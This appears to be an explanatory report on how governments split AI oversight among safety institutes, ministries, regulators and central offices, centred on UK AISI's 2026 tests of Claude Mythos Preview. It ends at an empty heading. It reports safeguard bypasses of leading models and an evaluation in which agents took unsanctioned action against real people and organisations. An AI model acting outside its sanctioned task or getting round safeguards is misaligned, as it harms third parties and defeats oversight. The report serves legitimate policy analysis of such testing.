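# How governments divide responsibility for AI among safety institutes, ministries and central offices

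## What has to be divided, and among which bodies?

Responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) within a national government usually lies with several bodies. A technical institute tests the most advanced models. Ministries deal with AI's effects on the fields they already run, such as defence, employment or copyright. Regulators hold firms to the law, and in some countries an office close to the head of government tries to keep the others consistent. Countries divide responsibility among these bodies differently, and both Britain and Australia changed their arrangements in 2026. The division affects who can examine a dangerous model, how early they can do so, and who can act on the danger.

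### One model, many decisions

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable available at the time. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic gave it to about 40 organisations and withheld it from the public. Within weeks, a surprisingly wide range of officials had to make decisions about it.

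Someone had to establish how dangerous Claude Mythos Preview was, and in Britain that task fell to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state-backed testing body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

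Defending networks is the job of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders, the ministers then responsible for technology and for security referred them to the NCSC for advice and said that regulators would advise their own sectors. The regulators had already started. By 12 April, officials from the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, were in talks with the NCSC, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury jointly told firms to find and repair vulnerabilities faster, under resilience rules that already applied to them. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black wrote to operators of essential services on behalf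 of the communications regulator Ofcom and warned them that Ofcom would follow up on their progress.

Whether government itself should use the model is a separate decision, and it was awkward in Washington because the Pentagon was trying to blacklist Anthropic. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that agencies asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget if they could have Mythos, and the office said it was looking into it. The departments of Energy and the Treasury had reason to want the model because they safeguard the electricity grid and the financial system, and it could reveal weaknesses in both. The budget office also sets the general terms on which agencies use AI. The think tank FAS describes the office's 2024 memorandum as a government-wide framework with risk assessments, safeguards for high-impact systems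 and a process for waivers.

Other questions fall outside cyber testing. Kendall and Jarvis described models doing work that once required rare expertise. A labour ministry has to ask what will happen to the people who have that expertise, and whether to change training programmes or unemployment support. The ministry in charge of copyright has to ask whether the developer copied its training data lawfully. The answer may depend on whether the country has a text and data mining exception, a rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. It doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is, so even a harmless model may have been trained on unlawfully copied data.

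### Five functions

These decisions call for five different kinds of work.

Finding facts means testing a model to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Developers run such tests themselves, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for the state to run them too: outsiders cannot verify the companies' results, and only governments can run tests that require very sensitive national security knowledge.

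Ministers propose laws and legislatures pass them. When Mythos appeared, the British Parliament was still considering a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to strengthen protection of critical services. Enforcing rules is a separate job for different staff, who demand documents, inspect firms and impose penalties, and who must be able to defend their decisions in court.

Promoting the industry means attracting investment, funding research and persuading firms to adopt AI. It belongs on the list, even though it sounds less like governing, because the minister responsible for it often also writes the rules and so has a reason to keep them light.

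The last responsibility to assign is settling disputes between ministries. If the defence ministry wants to cut off a supplier that the energy ministry wants to buy from, neither can overrule the other. Unless someone above both decides, the government will have two conflicting policies.

### Four kinds of body

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It usually has no power to compel companies, so its work matters only if others act on its findings. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers. The British government said at the start that its institute would not be a regulator, would not label any system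 "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

A line ministry is responsible for one field, such as industry, labour or home affairs, and has its own minister, budget and laws. Line ministries make most of the rules for AI and do most of the work of promoting it.

A regulator has legal power to enforce rules, for example by demanding information or imposing fines. The FCA and the European Union's AI Office are both regulators. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) explains that the AI Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions, and that it also has a unit that does the work of a safety institute.

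A central coordinating office serves the head of government or the cabinet and aligns the AI work of several ministries. It is a form of central agency, a much older type of body. Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, describes how central agencies such as finance ministries and budget offices use money and influence over legislation to make other departments follow the government's priorities. Officials at the centre can do this more easily because they have no department of their own to defend.

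| Body | Finding facts | Making rules | Enforcing rules | Promoting industry | Settling disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Main task | Advises; may draft voluntary standards | No | Marginal | No |
| Line ministry | Some, within its field | Main task | Usually leaves it to a regulator | Often, above all in industry ministries | Only by bargaining with equals |
| Regulator | Investigates firms it oversees | Detailed rules, within limits set in law | Main task | Rarely | No |
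| Central coordinating office | Relies on others | Sets priorities; ministries draft | No | Sometimes | Main task |

Actual governments don't divide the work as neatly as the table does. The US Commerce Department contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of a safety institute, which was reportedly testing Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The same department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, because it feared that attackers would bypass their safeguards. It lifted the controls in late June, according to *US commerce secretary says Anthropic has resolved its differences with the government*, a Chinese-language report (Yang Chen, 2026). In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, shared a stage with one of Anthropic's founders at a G20 meeting on innovation. One cabinet member therefore oversaw the testing,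 restriction and promotion of the same company's products. A body's functions and legal powers are a much better guide to its role than its name.

Safety institutes date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced the first one on the summit's second day, which was built from a months-old taskforce. The United States announced its own that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. According to the UK government's summary as chair, some countries and developers at the summit also agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. Central offices for AI are more recent. In July 2026 Australia announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, and Britain moved AI policy from a line ministry to the centre of government.

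### Why AI has no ministry of its own

Governments mostly divide their work by field, with ministries for areas such as transport, health and agriculture. Each ministry builds up specialists who know its field's laws and firms. A general-purpose AI model doesn't fit within one field, because the same model can find holes in a bank's software, draft a lawyer's contract or tutor a child. Dunlop calls AI "an expansive and ill-defined policy area" in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

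Chen reports in *Australia to establish government AI office to coordinate regulation* that Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, has compared AI with civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. The comparison supports the case for coordination, but aviation was easier to regulate. It could have its own authority because flying is a recognisable activity that happens in recognisable places. An authority for everything that uses AI would soon be supervising hospitals, banks and schools, which already have supervisors who understand them better.

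Araujo and colleagues sensibly argue that sectoral agencies should handle AI's effects in their sectors, while a dedicated body tracks the risks of the most advanced models, because those change faster than any ordinary ministry can follow. A bill can easily spend more than four months in a legislature, and Kendall and Jarvis report that UK AISI found frontier capabilities doubling in that time, compared with an earlier figure of eight months.

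Bodies that divide responsibility still have to coordinate, and Peters describes how coordination fails. Programmes may duplicate or contradict one another or leave gaps in coverage, and one organisation may create problems for another without consulting it. After the attacks of September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security required passports for travel to Canada and Mexico without informing the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them. Gaps and contradictions account for most of the coordination problems with AI so far.

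A gap opens when no body is responsible for a task, or when the responsible body lacks the means to do it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the American civilian agency that helps banks, power plants and other critical services defend themselves. Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, two sources told Axios, for *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that CISA did not have the model, although some other agencies did. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do. It is unclear why CISA did not also get access, but it had by then lost more than a third of its workforce. The national cyber director and the Treasury were negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, so the gap may not have lasted. Judging by the reporting, no government office had decided which agencies needed the model first. Anthropic drew up the access list, and agencies negotiated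 to be added. British intelligence officials, by contrast, said they had access through UK AISI.

The US government has taken contradictory positions on Anthropic, as Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told FedScoop for *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the use of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Yet by April the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was using Anthropic's Mythos, as Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). On 2 September Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic". A day later the defence under secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company was still a supply chain risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic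 still flagged as risk to defense industrial base, US official says*.

In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled against the government, citing the government's own use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, while Lin's ruling stayed in force, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This left firms without a single government position to consult when deciding whether they could safely do business with Anthropic.

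Disagreement between bodies becomes a failure only when their policies conflict and nobody with authority over both chooses between them. An army may reasonably want assurances from a supplier that an energy department can do without, and Peters notes that contradictory programmes often have good political reasons. Overlap can also be harmless. A British bank might have heard about Mythos from ministers, the NCSC and its own regulators, but they told it much the same thing. Merging the bodies may not solve the problem, since Peters observes that very large departments tend to turn coordination problems into internal ones. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency were already in the same department.

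### Testing, reporting and licensing

Any of these bodies could take on new powers over developers, and three quite different powers often go by the name of "mandatory testing".

A duty to allow testing requires a developer to give a government body or an independent evaluator access to a model. The developer may still release the model if the testers find something alarming, unless another law forbids it. How thorough the tests can be depends on what counts as access. Variengien and Martinet distinguish black-box access, where testers see only what goes in and comes out, from white-box access to the model's internals. They also distinguish access before the developer has tuned the model's behaviour from access afterwards. If a law gave testers only the access an ordinary customer gets, their tests would be fairly shallow.

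A duty to report leaves testing to the developer, who must send the results to government. One form is incident reporting, in which the developer notifies government when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or behaves in ways the developer did not intend. Reporting costs the state less because it needs fewer specialists of its own, but officials then depend on figures they cannot check.

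Licensing, the strictest of these powers, forbids release until an authority approves it. That authority must be willing to approve releases and take the blame if an approval proves wrong. The British institute's founding terms excluded it from this role. An institute of this type could run compulsory tests without changing much, but licensing would require it to become a regulator or pass its findings to one.

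UK AISI examined Mythos without any of these powers. It depended on Anthropic's consent, as a tester does under an access agreement, in which a developer voluntarily opens a model to a government body. Turning such agreements into law would also require a definition of "release". When Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders, Mythos had gone to about 40 organisations but not to the public, so a law that covered only public launches would not yet have applied to it.

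## What does a safety institute do, and where in government does it sit?

Anthropic agreed to let UK AISI test a model, but the institute also needed staff who could test it and officials willing to consider the results. Both depend partly on where in government an institute sits.

### Three tasks

*AI Safety Institutes* lists three tasks for safety institutes: evaluating AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. Evaluation gets most of the attention, but it depends on the research. Nobody yet knows how to determine the upper limit of what a model can do, and officials may learn little about next year's models from a test that works on this year's.

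Some of the research is on remedies. In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government's announcement lists the Canadian institute among the project's partners.

Institutes exchange software as well as findings. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and published its code, so evaluators elsewhere can use it instead of building their own and can rerun one another's tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. However, a flaw in a shared tool affects the results of everyone who uses it.

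At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of safety institutes. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members wanted to share what they learned about models' limits and to monitor incidents. Test results are harder to share than software because they may contain a company's secrets or information relevant to national security.

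Access to the models is even more uneven. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The German government had no access at first, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. In June 2026 Germany decided to found its own institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the country depends heavily on what partners abroad are willing to share until that institute has grown.

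### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts when a developer gives the institute access to a model, ideally before release. A minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI had access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Access was interrupted in September, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. Even when the institute's researchers have access to a model, they do not learn how the company trained it.

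Staff then choose which risks to look for, because they can't test for everything before a launch. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people, and models that act outside human control, for example by copying themselves. A model that discriminates against job applicants can still pass the whole evaluation, because nobody at the institute checked for discrimination.

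Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, so testers often reduce its safeguards and give it tools. Otherwise a poor score might only mean that the model refused the task. UK AISI's published tests of Mythos in April covered cyber skills. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. In the simulated attack on a company network, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

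Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute interpreted this result cautiously because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial part. Its performance was also still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computing. Such scores are therefore better treated as a minimum estimate of a model's ability than as a maximum, at least against networks as poorly defended as the simulated ones.

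Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model do what its developer has forbidden. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Indian Express, and its team needed about six hours to get past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such gaps are serious mainly when capability tests have shown that the model has dangerous knowledge or skills.

The institute then reports to the developer, which usually tries to fix the fault and tells the testers what it has done, though nothing obliges it to. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, adds that a company can mention government testing in its documents without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the fixes were adequate.

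The last step is advising government. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, describes UK AISI's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. The institute makes some of this evidence public. It published its Mythos results six days after Anthropic's announcement and told organisations to install security updates and control who can use their systems. It shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

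Wählisch's main worry about Germany is what happens if researchers find a serious threat: which authority can demand that the company correct it, and when the researchers must inform that authority. British ministers used the institute's findings when they wrote to business leaders about Mythos, but they did so by choice.

### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to its ministry. It compiled the early results in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in 2025. According to DIGIT's summary of the findings, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. Models also outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

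By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double from eight months to 4.7. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

Individual test results have gone out of date just as fast. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May, and it completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The April finding that Mythos could not complete the industrial simulation had held for about a month. That is a concern for anyone who plans to rely on a single test before release. The testers had also run out of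 simulations that the best models could not finish, and had to plan harder ones with active defences.

Other studies examine AI's effects on people, and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. In 2025 the institute published evidence that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Its largest study of agents identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities across finance, healthcare, customer support and other sectors, according to a ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament (2026).

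The AI Security Institute itself caused an incident in July 2026. It disclosed that it ran one cyber evaluation 122 times, and that in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had no purpose-built monitoring to follow the evaluation live. To its credit, the institute found and reported the failure itself, but safety institutes evidently need someone else to check their tests. Wählisch recommends that Germany set up an independent review of serious incidents from the start.

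### Staff, money and a new name

Until July 2026, UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has more than 100 technical staff, drawn from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advised the prime minister. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service, though some recruits gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

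Published figures for the institute's budget differ mostly because they cover different periods. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported a budget of £100 million "until 2030". *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey from the Centre for Future Generations that same year, shows that this description merges an initial investment of over £100 million with a separate promise to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030.

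The AI Security Institute's website lists its funding as £66 million per financial year. DSIT's annual report (DSIT, 2026) gives a total of £240 million within a research budget that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the same total. The website's figure may differ because it describes an earlier year.

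In October 2026 the government added £120 million, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Neither that report nor *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry association techUK, gives a period for the money. If the government spends it over the same four years, the total will be £360 million, or £90 million a year. The New York Times also gave a figure of £360 million, but it did so several months before the October increase, so its figure can't be this total and probably includes money spent since 2023.

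Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He confirmed the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better fitted the priorities the institute had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

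UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) describes the renamed institute's remit as narrower and reports a protest from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. The OECD's profile, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the remit as broader. Both have a point, since the institute took on work on crime and no longer claims to examine bias. It still works on safety in the older sense, studying whether models behave as intended and whether people can keep control of them.

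### Choosing a host

Few institutes have UK AISI's resources, according to published figures. These figures cover different years and kinds of spending, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Institute | Budget | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £240m for 2026–27 to 2029–30; a further £120m announced October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff (2026) | DSIT; The Straits Times |
| US CAISI | About $10m (2026) | About a dozen (2024) | The Indian Express; Araujo and colleagues |
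| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 | – | Centre for Future Generations |
| Singapore | S$50m to set up the host centre (2022) | – | Centre for Future Generations |
| EU AI Office (also a regulator) | €46.5m to set up (2024) | – | Centre for Future Generations |
| Germany | Proposals from €60m to at least €75m a year (2026) | – | Pralle and colleagues |

A German position paper, summarised in Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence*, attributes the British institute's success to strong technical leaders, quick decisions, computing power and close work with developers. It argues that talent matters more than structure. That is plausible, but structure determines how much an institute may pay talented people and how long it takes to hire them.

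Australia put its institute in a line ministry, the industry department. Britain did the same at first, putting UK AISI in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A ministry offers a budget, a cabinet minister to defend the institute, and daily contact with the officials who write AI policy. It can also get the institute's staff security clearances. While still in DSIT, UK AISI worked with the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. DSIT also allowed it a more competitive pay scale than the rest of the civil service.

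Being part of DSIT made the institute somewhat less independent. DSIT was also trying to attract AI companies to Britain, so the same minister was responsible for testing their products and for winning their investment. There is little sign that this softened the institute's published results, which have often embarrassed developers. It is harder to rule out that it softened the results the institute keeps private.

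The United States placed CAISI in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency. NIST is expert in measurement, which is much of what evaluation requires, and it does not regulate the companies whose cooperation CAISI needs. But it is a civilian agency and depends on others for much of the secret knowledge needed to test for weapons risks. Congress also funds it one year at a time. UK AISI's basic allocation is worth about $80 million a year at the New York Times's exchange rate, about eight times CAISI's budget, which makes it hard for CAISI to compete for the same researchers.

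Politics also affected the American institute, even though its host is a technical agency. In 2025 the Trump administration gave the institute its present name and gave more weight in its mission to national security, innovation and American competitiveness, as Wählisch recounts.

Other countries have placed their safety institutes in research organisations. South Korea's is part of a state-funded electronics laboratory, and Singapore's is a research centre at a university. Canada's industry ministry runs its institute, but research organisations do much of the science. Researchers at such organisations can usually publish freely, and the host already employs people with relevant skills. Singapore's centre had tested a frontier model by 2024, which was early for an institute built out of an existing body. However, institutes in research organisations are further from ministers and have less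 access to classified material.

An institute outside the civil service may still be unable to offer higher pay, because German law generally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, therefore asks for a statutory exemption. It also asks for a legal basis that would eventually give the institute access to classified material. Pralle and colleagues suggest a company wholly owned by the state. Germany already has one that funds high-risk inventions. It may decide for itself to pay more where it has compelling reasons, and may carry part of its budget over into the next year. Such a company would be more flexible than an agency but not necessarily more independent, because the government would still appoint the director and could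 issue instructions.

France built its institute with almost no new organisation. INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, joins four existing bodies that specialise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. It has no legal identity of its own. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security coordinates it, which brings good access to secrets because the secretariat handles them every day. The arrangement gave France experienced staff without a long recruitment drive, but they still work for four employers, each with its own terms and other work for them to do. INESIA's independence is also limited, because a security secretariat under the prime minister is unlikely to publish a finding that the prime minister wants to withhold.

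Britain moved UK AISI to the centre of government in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT. The centre can bring together the security agencies and several ministries more easily than a single department can. The gain may be modest in this case, because UK AISI already had the support of the prime minister's office. The move also had an immediate drawback, which was the time needed to reorganise. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported.

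Parliament may also find it harder to question a body at the centre of government. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, that it had requested a meeting almost two months earlier and had been offered a date when its members were away. This is one complaint, made soon after an upheaval, and may reflect only a scheduling problem.

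Germany's first arrangement shows the risk of having a regulator host the institute. Two ministries set the institute up in Berlin in August 2026, according to Invest in Berlin, and built it around the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. Both agencies have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues fear that a developer will hesitate to share a confidential model if the information might reach officials who can use it against the company. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings that don't identify a developer. Bitkom wants one ministry clearly in the lead, so that the institute does not have to wait for several to agree.

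It's hard to say which host works best, because UK AISI, the obvious success, had the prime minister's support and more money than its counterparts. It might have done well in almost any department. A government with less to spend probably gains more from a host that already employs the right scientists, provided the government also gives them access to classified information and a quick way to reach a minister.

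### What has changed since 2024

When Araujo and colleagues published their study in October 2024, seven jurisdictions had a safety institute or something close to one. The study treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as a first wave. These institutes focused on evaluation and also worked on research, standards and international cooperation. Araujo and colleagues recorded criticisms that the institutes were too specialised, that they might duplicate existing bodies such as standards organisations, and that their closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. They thought a second wave might pay more attention to innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety.

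Australia, India, Kenya, South Korea and now Germany have since joined the list. The expected turn towards innovation came most visibly in the first wave, when the American institute changed its name and mission. Britain narrowed its institute's public purpose to security in the same year. Germany's institute, by contrast, is to assess both the opportunities and the risks of advanced models. Like the first-wave institutes, it has no regulatory power.

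The worry about duplication has become more pressing in Britain, where UK AISI already studies both rogue agents and cyberattacks. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October Budget, as well as funding UK AISI, gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents, and £70 million to a centre at the NCSC for understanding the country's exposure to cyberattack.

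The UK government's ties to industry also include a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which it is setting up as an independent non-profit. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will receive £100 million of public money, along with computing, model access and support worth up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will develop defences against disease and is not meant to judge the companies' models, but much of its work will depend on two firms whose models UK AISI tests for biological risks.

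## What can a central coordinating office do that ministries cannot?

A central coordinating office can take disputes between ministries to the head of government for a decision. A safety institute can warn several ministries about the same model, but it cannot make them agree on a response. Most of the central office's work is more routine. It finds out what each ministry is planning, makes sure the right officials see a draft, and checks whether ministries have done what they promised.

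### Nine levels of coordination

Les Metcalfe, a scholar of public management, proposed a way to measure all this in a chapter of the OECD's *Regulatory Co-operation for an Interdependent World* (1994). His policy coordination scale came out of a comparison of the twelve countries then in the European Community, but Peters considers it relevant to almost any government. It has nine levels, which are easier to follow with AI examples:

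1. Ministries decide alone, each within its own field. The culture ministry reviews copyright while the labour ministry plans retraining, and neither needs the other's approval.
2. Ministries tell each other what they are doing. In March 2026 South Korea published a combined AI budget, as Digital Today reported, so each ministry can see what the others are paying for.
3. Ministries consult, which means that the others reply. An industry ministry sends out draft rules on AI in hiring, and the labour ministry objects to a definition before anyone publishes it.
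4. Ministries avoid contradicting each other in public. The British financial authorities managed this in their joint advice on frontier models, while the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department failed to over Anthropic.
5. Ministries look for a common policy. Industry and culture officials work out together when a developer must pay for training data.
6. A third party settles what they cannot. If industry and culture officials stay deadlocked over training data, the prime minister decides.
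7. The centre sets limits. A budget office forbids ministries to buy AI systems that nobody has assessed for risk, and leaves them free to choose among the rest.
8. The government agrees on priorities. It decides that protecting hospitals from AI-assisted attacks comes before AI tutors in schools, and ministries move staff accordingly.
9. One strategy governs everything, from the sites of data centres to the school curriculum, and ministries merely carry it out. Metcalfe included this level for completeness, as a limiting case.

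Each level depends on those below it. Metcalfe warns that common priorities will fail if nobody is sure who does what, or if ministries keep contesting an arbitrator's decisions. He thinks politicians are especially prone to assume the lower levels already exist. A prime minister who announces a national AI strategy has formally reached level 8. But if the health ministry has never told the cyber agency which hospitals use AI, level 2 is missing and the strategy may do little for hospitals.

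Metcalfe thinks the first level, a clear division of labour, is an important part of coordination because it leaves less to negotiate. He distinguishes negative coordination, which keeps organisations from working against each other, from positive coordination, in which they build a shared policy. Arbitration is a form of negative coordination and should come late. If a prime minister has to settle every dispute over AI, the ministries are probably consulting each other poorly.

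Ministries that can agree among themselves at level 5 don't need a higher level of coordination, and Peters lists several ways coordination does harm. It can dilute the expertise that specialised ministries exist to provide. Pooling information about citizens can threaten their privacy. Some duplication is also useful. Security services, for example, keep overlapping sources of intelligence so that one can catch what another misses or expose a false alarm. The same reasoning would support letting two agencies test a dangerous model separately.

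### Levers

A central office's most valuable asset is the leader's attention. Ministries send senior people to its meetings if they expect the prime minister to hear about the outcome. Some leaders appoint a "czar", an official with personal responsibility for one field who usually reports directly to them. Peters notes that czars can use the leader's political authority to press for better coordination, but that authority still belongs to the leader, and a minister the leader listens to can bypass them.

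Control of the cabinet agenda is a less visible power, which lets officials hold a proposal back until the ministries it affects have commented. Peters mentions a simple rule that ministers must give colleagues 48 hours' notice of a proposal. Two days is too short to analyse an AI bill, but long enough to learn that one is coming and ask for a delay. A clearance requirement goes further, because a proposal cannot move until the centre approves it. An office with that power could stop an industry ministry's bill on training data until the culture ministry had answered.

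A central office can also draft, or at least set the terms for, laws that several ministries are responsible for. Japan is extending this role. In July 2026 its government decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for AI, according to *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (Jiji Press, 2026).

A central office can also add up AI spending across ministries. Peters regards the annual budget as a chance to see which programmes need to work together, and South Korea's 741 AI projects in 41 ministries, worth 9.9 trillion won, suggest how hard that is without a central count. Publishing the total makes it harder for two ministries to fund the same project without anyone noticing, though it doesn't give the central office power to cut anything.

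Finally, a central office can coordinate through its staff, because officials on secondment know whom to call in their home ministry and which of its objections are serious. South Korea used appointments in a similar way in September 2026, when the government placed an official with long policy experience in the science ministry and one who had run major AI projects in the central committee, according to a Korean-language report for ZDNet Korea (Kim Dong-won, 2026).

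### Common weaknesses

Central offices rarely control much money. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, is one of the stronger central offices, but it does not hold the funds for the country's largest AI projects. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that developing a frontier model would take at least 3.5 trillion won, about $2.4 billion. Herald Business' *Deputy PM Bae calls for W3.5tr investment to develop frontier AI* reports that his ministry was discussing the sum with the finance ministry and others. Computing power was allocated separately, by a meeting of science and technology ministers, also under Bae, that approved 520 advanced processors for new government AI projects, according to Herald Business' *Gov't to allocate 520 GPUs to new AI projects*.

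Many central offices also have no basis in statute, so a leader can create one in a day and the next leader can close it as quickly. Without a legal right to see ministries' papers, staff depend on goodwill, and ministries tend to stop cooperating when they have something to hide. Peters observes that organisations often hoard information because it gives them power.

South Korea's dependence on a few people for AI policy caused trouble in 2026. The president's senior AI secretary, the committee's full-time vice chair and the science minister had shared responsibility for it, but by mid-May the first two had left to run for election. Bae, the science minister, took over the vice chair's job while still responsible for research, telecommunications, the post office and cybersecurity, and Digital Today quotes people in the industry who worried about the workload. Financial News' *Rapid policy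 decisions, active coordination on key issues* (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the former AI secretary, took office as permanent vice chair on 31 August and promised faster decisions. Money Today (2026) quotes a vice chair as saying that many key issues had piled up during a four-month leadership vacuum.

The committee had had a statutory basis since January, but this did not prevent the vacuum, because the statute kept the committee in existence without ensuring that anyone did its work.

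### Six countries on the scale

Australia, Britain and the United States all set up central bodies for AI in 2026. Six Asian governments use a wider range of designs. Placing them on Metcalfe's scale takes judgement, partly because a body may have done much less than it has a mandate to do.

| Country | Central body | Led by | Legal form | Level by design | Level shown in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
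| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters | Prime minister | Statutory body under the cabinet | 8 | Unclear beyond one national plan |
| South Korea | National AI Strategy Committee | President | Statutory committee | 8 | 5, with first steps at 7 |
| India | AI Governance and Economic Group | IT minister | Inter-ministerial group | 5 | Unclear |
| Malaysia | AI Malaysia Berhad | Answers to the digital ministry | Company | 3 | Unclear |
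| Singapore | National AI Council | Prime minister | Council of the government | 8 | Unclear |
| China | Party commissions | Party leaders | Party bodies above the ministries | 8 | At least 5 |

#### Japan

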